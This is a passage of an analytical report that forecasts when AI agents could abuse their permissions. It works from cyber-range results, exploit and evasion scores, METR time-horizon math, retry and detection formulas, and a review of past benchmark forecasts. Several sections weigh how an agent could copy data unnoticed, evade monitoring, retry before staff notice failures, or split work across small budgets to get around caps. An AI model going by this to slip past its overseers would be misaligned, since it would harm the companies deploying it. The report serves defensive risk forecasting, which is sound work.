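The table also shows the product effect within a single skill. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the average number of ExploitBench stages less than doubled, while the number of complete exploits rose about fifty-fold. A forecaster who tracked only complete exploits would have seen almost none before Opus 5.

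According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, Anthropic says Opus 5 is weaker at exploit development by design, because it avoided training the model on offensive tasks. In the system card, Anthropic claims only that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks and that whatever cyber skill the model has probably comes from general improvement. If so, general improvement produced large gains in both discovery and exploit development, which supports the single-ability view. That view has limits, though, because Opus 5 still trails Mythos 5 even though Anthropic rates the two models as comparable in AI research ability.

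The size of the gain in discovery is also uncertain because two sources report different crash rates for Opus 4.8 on OSS-Fuzz. Epoch, citing the earlier system card for Mythos 5, gives 61.5%, whereas the Opus 5 card gives 38.5%. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so one of them may be the share of targets on which the model failed. Anthropic may also have changed the set of targets. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by either 18 or 41 percentage points, depending on which figure is right.

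### Part scores beside whole-task scores

Irregular tests single skills and whole scenarios on the same models, so its results allow a direct check of the product. Its single-skill tasks cover attacks on simulated networks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evasion (avoiding detection by security tools). The first three rows and the last come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and the fourth is the product of the first three.

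| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Product of the three | 41% | 52% |
| Whole scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |

The product rises by about a quarter, but success on whole scenarios more than doubles. Evasion, the weakest skill, hardly changes, so it can't explain the improvement. A forecaster who assumed that evasion limited overall success would have expected almost no progress.

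One explanation is that a scenario may require a model to exploit flaws several times. A model that succeeds 85% of the time at each step would complete five steps only 44% of the time, compared with 100% for a model that never fails. Another explanation is better planning and recovery, which the single-skill tasks don't measure. Evasion may also matter less in the scenarios than its score suggests. The scenarios include monitoring that responds to the attacker, but Irregular does not report how often detection ended a run.

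The part scores are also too imprecise to multiply many of them together. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gave the model 91% for finding and exploiting flaws, while the later report gave it 85%. Over 32 steps, a 91% success rate per step gives a 4.9% chance of completing the chain, about nine times the 0.6% chance at 85%.

CyScenarioBench scores need similar care, because a trend line through all of them would mix progress with changes in the test. The earlier figures of 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 16.6% for Opus 4.8 come from Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5, but the Opus 5 system card gives the same models 47.0% and 24.4% on a subset of nine challenges. GPT-6 Astra's 59% comes from ten scenarios.

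The Last Ones gives a more consistent series. AISI reports that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten runs. If the steps were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, these averages would imply success rates of about 95.3% and 97.6% per step. The first full completions would then have come with an improvement of just over two percentage points per step.

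The same calculation predicts that Opus 4.6 would finish 22% of its runs and Mythos Preview 46%, and both finished fewer than predicted. Ten runs per model are too few to rule out chance, but one would expect this shortfall if a few especially hard steps stopped most of the runs. Partial credit is least useful for predicting when a model will finish if hard steps stop runs in this way.

AISI has since seen an extreme example in "Doing Life", a newer range with basic defences. In its best attempt, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, but the completion rate was still zero for every model as of July 2026. Opus 5 completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, so the models' ranking depends on whether they are compared by best attempt or by average.

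Scores on hard single tasks were a rough guide to which models would complete a cyber range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that on AISI's expert-level tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.5 71.4%. Only the last two had completed the range The Last Ones by then. The scores were less useful for comparing those two models. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the tasks, but *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in later tests GPT-5.5 finished the range in three of ten attempts, while a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six.

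High scores on component skills did not indicate that a model would soon solve the Zero Energy range. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged at least 85% on Irregular's network and exploitation tasks but never finished the range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

### Which skill to watch

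The skill to watch is the one that most limits the agent on the routes its permissions allow. To find it, the forecaster lists the steps that remain after the agent has used its access, leaving out any the agent could bypass, however low its score on them. Under the product model, making a skill perfect divides P by that skill's current score, so perfecting the lowest-scoring skill among the remaining steps would raise P the most.

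Exploit-development scores can be a misleading guide to whether an agent could move to another system. Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 on exploits, yet it finished The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts, and AISI judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured networks once inside. AISI builds its ranges around weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials, so an attacker probably has little need for difficult new exploits. For a company with a similar network, completed range runs are a better guide than any exploit score. Exploit development deserves more attention where the company has removed the easy weaknesses, although the score may have little room left to rise, since OpenAI reports 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench.

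Discovery scores are less useful as a warning for either kind of network. Models were already good at discovery before they could complete the ranges, so a high score doesn't show whether they can carry out the rest of the attack.

Concealment is the skill to watch when an agent could copy data unnoticed, because the agent already has access and copying takes little time. Irregular's evasion scores barely changed across three OpenAI models: 54% for GPT-5.5, between 51% and 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol in two reports, and 52% for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had already named operational security, the ability to keep an operation hidden, as a remaining limit. Results on SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena, Anthropic's tests of covert action, don't follow general ability closely either. Opus 5 acted more stealthily than some recent models but less so than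 Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced three months earlier.

A flat trend can't be used to predict when concealment will become reliable, but it doesn't rule out covert copying. If the company's threshold is 50% reliability, an evasion score of 52% on comparable defences already meets it. An average near 50% may also combine security tools that the model always evades with others it never evades. The company can only find out which group its own monitoring resembles by testing the model against that monitoring.

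Even a failed run may not show which skill is weak. Mythos Preview at first failed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure was no evidence that it lacked industrial skills. Experts can also misjudge which steps are hard. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real software and devices, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be hard but only 30% of those it had predicted would be medium.

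An operation lasting weeks may be limited by a skill that no single-skill test measures. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol performed worse when a task required coherent reasoning over a long period or quick decisions under time pressure, even though the model had solved every single-skill task at least once. Only tests of whole operations measure planning and recovery, so a forecaster should use whole-task scores to estimate when agents could carry out this kind of abuse, once those scores rise above zero.

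Before then, the scores for individual skills or steps can at best give a range. If failures tend to cluster, and the agent has one route and one try at each step, its chance of success lies between the product of the scores and the lowest score. Four skills at 0.9 and one at 0.3 give a useful range of 20% to 30%, but 32 steps at 0.9 give a range of 3% to 90%, which is too wide to forecast a date.

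## Reliability, repeated attempts and spending

The date when abuse becomes feasible also depends on how reliable a single attempt must be, how many attempts the agent gets and how much computing it can use on them.

### Half the time, or four times in five

METR estimates time horizons at both 50% and 80% reliability. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR's current task suite, and the others come from the older one.

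| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 26 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |

From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon gained one minute, so a forecaster would have seen rapid progress or almost none depending on which reliability they required. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* said that the two horizons had previously moved together, and some suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. METR expects horizons at higher reliabilities to follow a similar trend.

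If they do, the delay between "half the time" and "four times in five" for a task of fixed length is

delay = doubling time × log2(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio between the two horizons equals two doublings, or 14 months at the seven-month doubling time METR reported then. For Opus 4.6, it equals 3.4 doublings, or about ten months at 89 days each. The delay has shrunk proportionally less than the doubling time because the ratio has grown.

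Some of that gap comes from the curve-fitting, since occasional failures on easy tasks flatten Opus 4.6's curve. METR also tried fitting every model's curve with the same slope, which predicted unseen results better than its standard method. With a rough correction for noise in the human times, this version gave Opus 4.6 horizons of 7 hours 51 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes. Based on those figures, the delay is about seven months.

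A trend in 80% horizons may also be a poor guide to how soon agents will do eight-hour tasks reliably. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so a horizon can grow from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 80% horizons of the 2025 models in the table all lie in the range where difficulty hardly rises.

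### A constant rate of failure

A simple model connects all the reliability levels. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. With a 50% horizon of h, its chance of completing a task of length t is

success = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This half-life model multiplies the chances of success at each step, as in the previous section, but divides the task into ever smaller steps. Ord found that it fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter per AI model instead of two.

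Solving for the length gives a horizon of h × log2(1/p) at any reliability p. The delays in the table assume that horizons double every 89 days.

| Reliability | Share of the 50% horizon | With a 12-hour 50% horizon | Delay after 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 3.9 hours | 5 months |
| 90% | 0.152 | 1.8 hours | 8 months |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 10 minutes | 18 months |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 1 minute | 28 months |

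Above 90% reliability, each extra nine divides the time horizon by roughly ten. Ord estimated that each extra nine takes about two years of progress if the horizon doubles every seven months. With a doubling time of 89 days, it takes about ten months.

The model predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours for Opus 4.6, more than three times METR's estimate of 70 minutes, so it overestimates success on short tasks. It underestimates success on long ones, predicting 25% on 24-hour tasks, where METR's fitted curve gives about 40%.

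Ord withdrew the model in February 2026 after Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change during a task. The fitted rate fell as tasks went on for every AI model Hamilton tested. Ord accepted that result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Taken literally, it means that an agent that gets through the first hour of a task without failing is less likely to fail in the second.

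Ord had raised another possible explanation in a footnote to the original paper. The failure rate could stay constant within each task but differ between tasks. Suppose an agent's half-life is 30 minutes on a fifth of all tasks and 18 hours on the rest. Its average success rate is then 80% on 70-minute tasks and 50% on 12-hour tasks, which matches METR's figures for Opus 4.6, even though its failure rate never falls during a task. Its 80% horizon is nearly six hours on the easier tasks and under ten minutes on the harder ones, so the overall figure of 70 minutes describes neither kind.

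Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of success against task length can't distinguish the two explanations when it is this flat. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In METR's data, the model passes every run or fails every run in 83% of the sets of runs, against about 60% if runs were independent. Tasks of the same length therefore differ a great deal in difficulty for a given agent. Zhao found no good evidence that failure rates fall within a task. The rates of five leading models seemed to rise in the older data, but in the newer data that finding disappeared once Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times.

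This variation also makes "80% reliable" ambiguous. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) distinguishes success on a task of average difficulty for its length from success on a task picked at random. For one leading model, probably Opus 4.5, Moss's 80% horizon was around 110 minutes on the first definition and 5 minutes on the second. METR's figure was 42 minutes. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that its method is closer to the random-task definition. A statistician who works with METR had also used that definition and got about twice METR's values for recent models, so the 5 minutes is probably too low. A forecaster who knows only how long the abuse would take a person should still use the random-task figure. Trial runs on a copy of the company's systems would show how hard the task is for its length.

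The estimated time horizon at 99% reliability depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of ten minutes, whereas METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.6 gives about 20 seconds. Hamilton's curve and METR's nearly coincide between 20% and 80%, but Ord notes that they differ twentyfold at 99%, and calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Extrapolation therefore can't usefully predict when agents will be capable of an abuse that requires 99% reliability.

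### When one success is enough

Many kinds of abuse need far less than 80% on each attempt. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's range "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. If an agent has that 30% chance each time, and failures cost it nothing, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds on 30% of independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. With ten free attempts, it needs only a 15% chance on each to have an 80% chance overall. If success rates fall with task length as steeply as GPT-5's do, and the task length models can handle doubles every 89 days, models reach 15% on tasks of a given length about 16 months before they reach 80%. Retries can therefore bring forward the date when a model has an 80% chance of success by more than a year.

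A guarded system doesn't allow free retries. Suppose someone notices each failure with probability q and ends the agent's access. The agent succeeds at once with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − q) it fails unnoticed and is back where it started. Its chance P of eventual success therefore satisfies P = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)P, which gives

P = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, P is 68%. More attempts can't raise the probability above that, and ten attempts bring it within half a percentage point of that limit.

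| Success per attempt | Staff notice 5% of failures | 20% | 50% | Every failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 36% | 18% | 10% |
| 30% | 90% | 68% | 46% | 30% |
| 50% | 95% | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| 80% | 99% | 95% | 89% | 80% |

The formula is simpler in odds. The agent's odds of eventual success equal its odds on one attempt divided by q, the share of failures the company notices, so doubling q halves the odds of eventual success. On a curve with GPT-5's slope, an agent needs about three and a half months of progress to make up for each doubling. Noticing half of all failures instead of one in twenty would therefore delay feasibility by almost a year. The calculation assumes that staff act before the next attempt. If they read alerts the next day, an agent that makes an attempt every few minutes can retry many times before a noticed failure stops it.

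### Why attempts fail together

Attempts are rarely independent, because the same model meets the same obstacle each time. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the past software flaws in the CyberGym benchmark in one attempt with a limit of $2. Given 30 attempts and no such limit, it reproduced 66.7%. If each attempt had an independent 28.9% chance of success, 30 attempts would have reproduced more than 99.9%. The model also found previously unknown flaws in 5% of programs with one attempt and in just over 33% with 30, whereas independent attempts would have found them in 79%.

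The formula fails here because 28.9% is an average over different programs. If an agent always succeeds on three tasks in ten and never on the other seven, it will have solved 30% of them after one attempt and still 30% after ten. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) shows more generally that when repeated attempts share conditions such as the difficulty of the task, the chance of at least one success is at most what the formula gives, and the chance of succeeding every time is at least what it would be if the attempts were independent.

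Both effects appear in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of agents on 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of attempts and solved 47% of the tasks all 20 times. If every attempt had an independent 58% chance of success, Astra would solve only about one task in 50,000 all 20 times. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time. Astra ranked fifth on single-attempt success and second, behind Claude Opus 5, on consistency.

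An abuse that repeats a small action every day depends on the agent's consistency. An agent with a 95% chance of avoiding a mistake on any one day would have only a 34% chance of avoiding one for 21 days if the days were independent, but up to a 95% chance if the same obstacles determined the outcome every day. METR's data suggest something in between. Zhao cites an analysis in which the 50% horizon for succeeding four times in a row is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for succeeding once. It would be four times shorter if every task of a given length had the same constant failure rate.

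The formula is better suited to repeated attempts at one fixed target, such as AISI's runs on a single range. But ten runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, which puts the chance of at least one success in ten attempts between 50% and almost 100%.

Real retries also differ from test runs, which start afresh each time. An agent that keeps notes can learn from its failures, so its later attempts may be better than the first and the formula may give too low a figure. A failed attempt can also make the next one harder, for instance by locking an account or prompting an administrator to fix the weakness.

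### What extra tokens buy

A larger token budget allows more or longer attempts. AISI found that performance on its ranges would probably keep rising beyond 100 million tokens, but it capped its time-horizon tests at 2.5 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly finds, across benchmarks, that low-budget tests can miss abilities that appear only with a larger budget, and that the best way to use the extra tokens varies by task.

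Other tests found much smaller gains. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a far larger token budget made almost no difference to one anonymous model's performance on *Cybench*. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents tasked with improving other models. On a set of school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget. On harder tasks, the agents spent the extra tokens refining their initial strategy, even when the task required a different one.

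These results are consistent if extra tokens help an agent that would otherwise run out of budget while it still had useful things to try. A 32-step range takes many actions even when the agent knows what to do, and recent models can stay on course long enough to benefit from a larger budget. A model may fail a puzzle that needs one insight however many tokens it uses. The benefit also depends on the kind of work. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), higher spending raised success on *Cybench* by amounts that varied across models, but it did not meaningfully improve results on a test of defensive security work.

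A forecaster should therefore plot a model's success against its budget before fitting a trend over time. If the curve is flat at the budget of interest, the spending cap hardly affects the score. If it is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is a lower bound on what the model could do with a larger budget.

### Whose budget to assume

A forecaster who argues that an agent can't abuse its permissions should assume the best-funded run. Such runs are inexpensive. By Anthropic's figures, 30 attempts at one CyberGym task cost about $45, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range cost $168. A company that spends thousands of dollars a month on its coding agent might not notice either sum.

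A record with no abuse should be interpreted using the budget the agent had in the actual deployment. If the abuse takes 50 million tokens and the company never let its agent use more than two million, the record is uninformative. This holds only if the cap covers the whole operation, because an agent that can save notes in one job and continue in the next, or start other agents, can spread the work over many small budgets.

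The two assumptions can give very different dates. In Lyptus's cyber tests, giving GPT-5.3-Codex five times as many tokens lengthened its horizon by as much as ten months of progress. AISI's two budgets differ by a factor of 40, so the gap between dates could be wider there, unless the gains from extra tokens level off first. The company can check which assumption is closer to its own use in its usage logs, which record how many tokens its agent used on each job and in total.

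## Forecasts made in advance, and what happened

Each of the choices described so far can move a forecast by months. Past forecasts show how large the errors have been, provided they were made before the results came in. The forecasts below concern the test scores and trends from which a forecast of permission abuse would start, not the abuse itself.

### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI progress, asked people to predict the best benchmark scores of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results a year later. About three-quarters of the respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so general scepticism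 about AI is unlikely to explain any forecast that underestimated progress.

The largest miss was on *Cybench*, a set of 40 security puzzles. The median forecast for the best score by the end of 2025 was 62%, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 82%. Epoch read respondents' few dozen written rationales and suggests two main reasons for the miss. Some respondents relied on a sense that the benchmark was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected developers to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that excels at hacking puzzles attracts scrutiny. This second group was predicting what companies would publish, which is less relevant to forecasting abuse than what models can do.

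Binksmith and colleagues also disclose that they had told respondents the best score so far was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The forecast rise from 35% to 62% triples the odds of success. Tripling the odds from 45% gives 71%, so the outdated starting score could account for almost half of the 20-point miss.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults in real software for a model to repair, respondents instead forecast too high a score, 88% against an actual best of 80.9%. According to Epoch, respondents argued that reasoning models suit coding tasks, that developers train their models to do well on this benchmark, and that scores usually climb quickly in the steep middle of the S-curve. Epoch considers these arguments broadly right and finds the shortfall slightly puzzling.

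The starting score may explain part of the overestimate. During the survey, OpenAI announced its model o3 with a reported score of 71.7%, and some respondents reasoned from that figure. Binksmith and colleagues say that it counted the best of five attempts, which the survey's rules did not allow, and that the best eligible score was 62%. A rise from 71.7% to 88% multiplies the odds of solving a problem by 2.9. The same increase in odds from 62% gives 83%, close to the actual result. The test's ceiling may also have mattered. In Epoch's runs, all the models together had solved only 87% of the problems, so a forecast of 88% required one model to solve more than all of them combined.

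Respondents came closest on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. This was partly luck, because the overall median fell between those of two groups that were both wrong. Among people who responded before the o3 announcement, when the best score was 2%, the median forecast was about 30 points too low. OpenAI then reported roughly 24% for o3, and the median among later respondents was about 10 points too high.

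The forecast for RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research tasks, was also close, at 1.1 against a result of 1.13. A score of 1 matches the experts' reference solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored the 1.13 on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch thinks other models of late 2025 might have scored higher. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, respondents forecast 60% and the best score was 72.6%. That comparison is loose because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

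About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, 86% or 87% of these ranges contained it. The share was 76.5% for FrontierMath and 70% for *Cybench*. The *Cybench* result therefore surprised these respondents more than the other four, but most had allowed for it. They did worse on the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, the outcome was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of the ranges contained it.

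Survey respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium during 2025, and a 65% chance that it would do the same for autonomy. It did both by April. They gave only a 30% chance to a "high" rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Epoch counts that as having happened too. But Binksmith and colleagues had written in May 2025 that nobody could resolve this question, because OpenAI had replaced the framework that defined the ratings. A company can redefine a threshold before the forecast date, so any forecast of when a model will cross it may become impossible to resolve.

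### A formula on the same benchmarks

Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts in February 2025, soon after the survey closed. Their Elo-based formula predicted that agents with the best publicly known tools would score 66% on Cybench and 87% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026. The best scores by then were 82% and 80.9%.

The survey's respondents had forecast 62% and 88%, so their errors were nearly the same as the formula's. This weakens Epoch's first explanation for the *Cybench* miss, because if respondents had ignored the trend, using the formula would have improved their forecast by only four points.

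The forecast for a *Cybench* score of 90% did worse. The best guess was December 2026, with a 95% interval that began in April 2026. Anthropic reported 93% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, ten months before the best guess and two months before the interval began. Anthropic left out three of the 40 tasks because of "infrastructural and timing constraints", so the model may not have passed 90% on the full set. It would have scored 86% if it had failed all three every time, and it needed an average success rate of 53% on them to reach 90%. Since it averaged 93% on the other 37 tasks, it would very probably have managed that, unless the missing three were unusually hard.

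Differences in elicitation help explain why the formula was too slow on one benchmark and too fast on the other. Pimpale and colleagues ran a deliberately simple agent, limited to 50 messages and two million tokens per task. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved about 33% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, while the best public agent using the same model solved 62.2%. Other developers had already put great effort into this benchmark, and the forecast for January 2026 was 33 points higher with the best tools than with the simple agent. On *Cybench* the difference was only 11 points, which Pimpale and colleagues attributed to how little anyone had yet done to improve performance there. Much of the gain from better tools on *Cybench* was therefore still to come, and the formula had no data from which to predict it.

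On RE-Bench, the formula predicted a score of 0.73 for January 2026 and put the experts' level, a score of 1, around December 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 1.13 by the end of 2025, so the best guess was about a year too late. The result still fell within the 95% interval, but almost any result would have, because the interval spanned nearly eight years. The data came from METR, which had not spent much effort on elicitation.

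RE-Bench scores also depend heavily on spending. When the AI Digest survey opened, the best score was 0.61. Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved it by making 128 half-hour attempts at each task and keeping the best, at a total cost of about $1,300. The formula did not include such spending.

Anthropic wrote that the 93% was to be expected from the trajectory of earlier models, and a rough calculation supports this. In Anthropic's tests on the same subset of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60% and Opus 4.5, released eight weeks later, scored 79%. If the odds of success had kept growing at that rate for the ten weeks until Opus 4.6, the score would have been 93%. Two models are far too few for a reliable trend, and it is easy to pick two that fit once the result is known. But by November 2025 the best score was already 16 points above the formula's figure for January, which was enough reason to refit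 the curve.

### AI 2027

Some prominent forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depicts AI systems taking over all coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that, overall, the quantitative measures advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, so the AI Futures Project prefers to average by category.

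In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 74.5%. The 72% is presumably the o3 result again. If so, the comparison understates progress, because the 72% is a best-of-five score and the 74.5% comes from single attempts.

The grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the forecast. METR's 80% horizon for software work advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the project's original graph, which contained an error.

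Even the better grade is weak evidence about later years, because the central trajectory steepens. It reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. The longest 80% horizon METR had posted by 8 May was 3 hours 6 minutes, so the horizon would have had to double every six or seven weeks for the rest of the year. Three working weeks is also the earlier threshold for an operation that lasts weeks, so a company that relied on this trajectory would have expected agents to become capable of such abuse, at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026.

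Naam argues that *AI 2027* is even less accurate about work inside AI companies. In his reading of OpenAI's internal data, the length of real tasks that agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the scenario or METR's trend implied.

In the AI Digest survey, forecasters who expected fast progress did better on some benchmarks and worse on others. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st among about 410 forecasters. They did especially well on Cybench. Their worst results were on SWE-bench Verified for one of them and RE-Bench for the other two, in each case because they predicted too much progress. Assuming faster progress everywhere would have reduced the error on Cybench but increased it on some other benchmarks.

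### An expert panel in 2026

In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from AI experts, 3.5 hours from superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) and 3 hours from the public.

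On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR posted the result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced that model almost two weeks before the survey opened. Most of the progress the experts expected by December had therefore already happened when they answered, although METR had not yet published the measurement.

Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December means doubling about every seven months, which was METR's long-run rate. But AISI had found that METR's 80% horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, 1.5 hours would have grown to about six hours by the end of December. The experts apparently expected a return to the slower pace or disregarded the trend.

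The question runs to the end of December 2026, but the experts' figure is probably already too low. Press coverage of METR's November evaluations said that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks about a working week long. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the ratios between 50% and 80% horizons in METR's earlier data imply an 80% horizon of about 3.6 to 10 hours. This is only a rough check because METR used new tasks.

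The panel also estimated when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. Extending Mythos Preview's horizon at AISI's rate gives the autumn of 2026. Switching between METR's fitted doubling times would move that date by much less than the gap to 2030, so most of the gap comes from the experts' view that the recent trend would not last.

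### One jump or a faster trend

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a new model, Mythos Preview, scored well above the earlier trend on the company's own capability index. Anthropic fitted one line to the models before a chosen point and a steeper line to the models after it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 index points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The second estimate relied almost entirely on one increase over two months. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

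Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend line. In May, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview was not far off trend on Epoch's broader index, and that METR's 80% horizons looked less alarming than its 50% horizons. The 80% horizons were much shorter, but the longest 80% horizon had doubled with Mythos Preview alone, so the stricter standard did not show slower progress.

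By November the evidence favoured a faster trend. The 1.9-fold acceleration METR found at Anthropic is close to the 1.86 from the spring and far below the 4.3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published its own estimate of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. Those unreleased models are evidence against a single step at Mythos Preview followed by the old pace, though the commentator Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for it.

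Even well-informed people had expected less. According to Zvi, METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would speed up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. Early in the year, the AI Futures Project judged progress to be behind that prediction, but Zvi considers METR's findings several months ahead of the scenario. The two figures are not directly comparable, since growth in an index also reflects computing power and human research.

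METR's estimate is also uncertain, with the true acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. According to Infobae, METR thinks that the index could exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

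### The forecasts side by side

In the table, "too slow" means that progress was faster than forecast.

| Who | When | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | *Cybench*: 62% by end of 2025 | 82% | Too slow |
| AI Digest respondents | Same | SWE-bench Verified: 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| AI Digest respondents | Same | RE-Bench: 1.1 | 1.13, on five of seven tasks | Close |
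| AI Digest respondents | Same | OSWorld: 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| AI Digest respondents | Same | FrontierMath: 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Feb 2025 | *Cybench*: 66% by Jan 2026 | 82% | Too slow |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Same | *Cybench*: 90% around Dec 2026 | 93% in Feb 2026, on 37 of 40 tasks | Too slow by about ten months |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Same | SWE-bench Verified: 87% by Jan 2026 | 80.9% | Too fast |
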